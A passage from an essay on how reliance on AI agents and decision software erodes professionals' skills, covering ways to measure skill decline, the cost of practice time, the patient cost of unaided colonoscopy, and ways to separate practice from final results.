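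Di Santi and Florida measure decline as the change in unaided score divided by the time between tests. If a team solves 34 of 40 cases in January and 31 of 40 in July, its score has dropped from 85% to 77.5%, or 1.25 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida would treat any fall as a sign that people are losing ability. But a difference of three cases could easily be luck, so the team should wait for several results before it changes anything.

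The team could also check what people remember of the agent's work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants lost access to the AI after finishing a task and had to summarise the root cause of the problem, as if their boss had just asked. An engineer could try to summarise the cause of a failure that the agent fixed last month. If she can't, she may have approved a repair she didn't understand.

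### What practice costs

This schedule would take 392 hours a year, or about 3% of the team's working time if each engineer works 1,700 hours. Preparing the cases would take additional time. Suppose a practised engineer ends an outage in two hours instead of ten, and each hour of outage costs the firm as much as 50 hours of staff time. The schedule then saves the equivalent of 400 staff hours per outage, so it roughly breaks even if the agent fails in this way once a year and loses money if that happens only once in five years.

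Operators can practise safely on past failures because nobody is waiting for the result, but practising on real work can harm someone. If the software used in colonoscopy raises detection by eight percentage points, as trials suggest, and doctors did one examination in ten without it, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients in every 1,000. Those patients' adenomas would be missed to preserve a skill that mostly benefits others, and the patients might reasonably object if asked.

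The argument for setting aside time to practice is strongest for skills that people need immediately. Employers see the time they save today but may not notice a loss of skill until the machine fails, so left to themselves they will probably provide too little practice. Beginners also need practice to become experts at all.

There is also a serious argument against having professionals do some work unaided. Nobody has shown that a given amount of unaided work preserves their skill, so an employer might accept worse results today and get little in return. As machines improve, unaided results fall further short of what aided work would achieve, and the occasions that call for the skill may become rarer.

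Employers can often avoid much of this conflict by separating practice from the final result. A radiologist can read a scan and write down her findings before she sees the software's. This takes her more time, but she gets practice and immediate feedback, and the patient still benefits from both readings. Pilots can't separate practice from the result when they land a real plane, so airlines pay for simulators.
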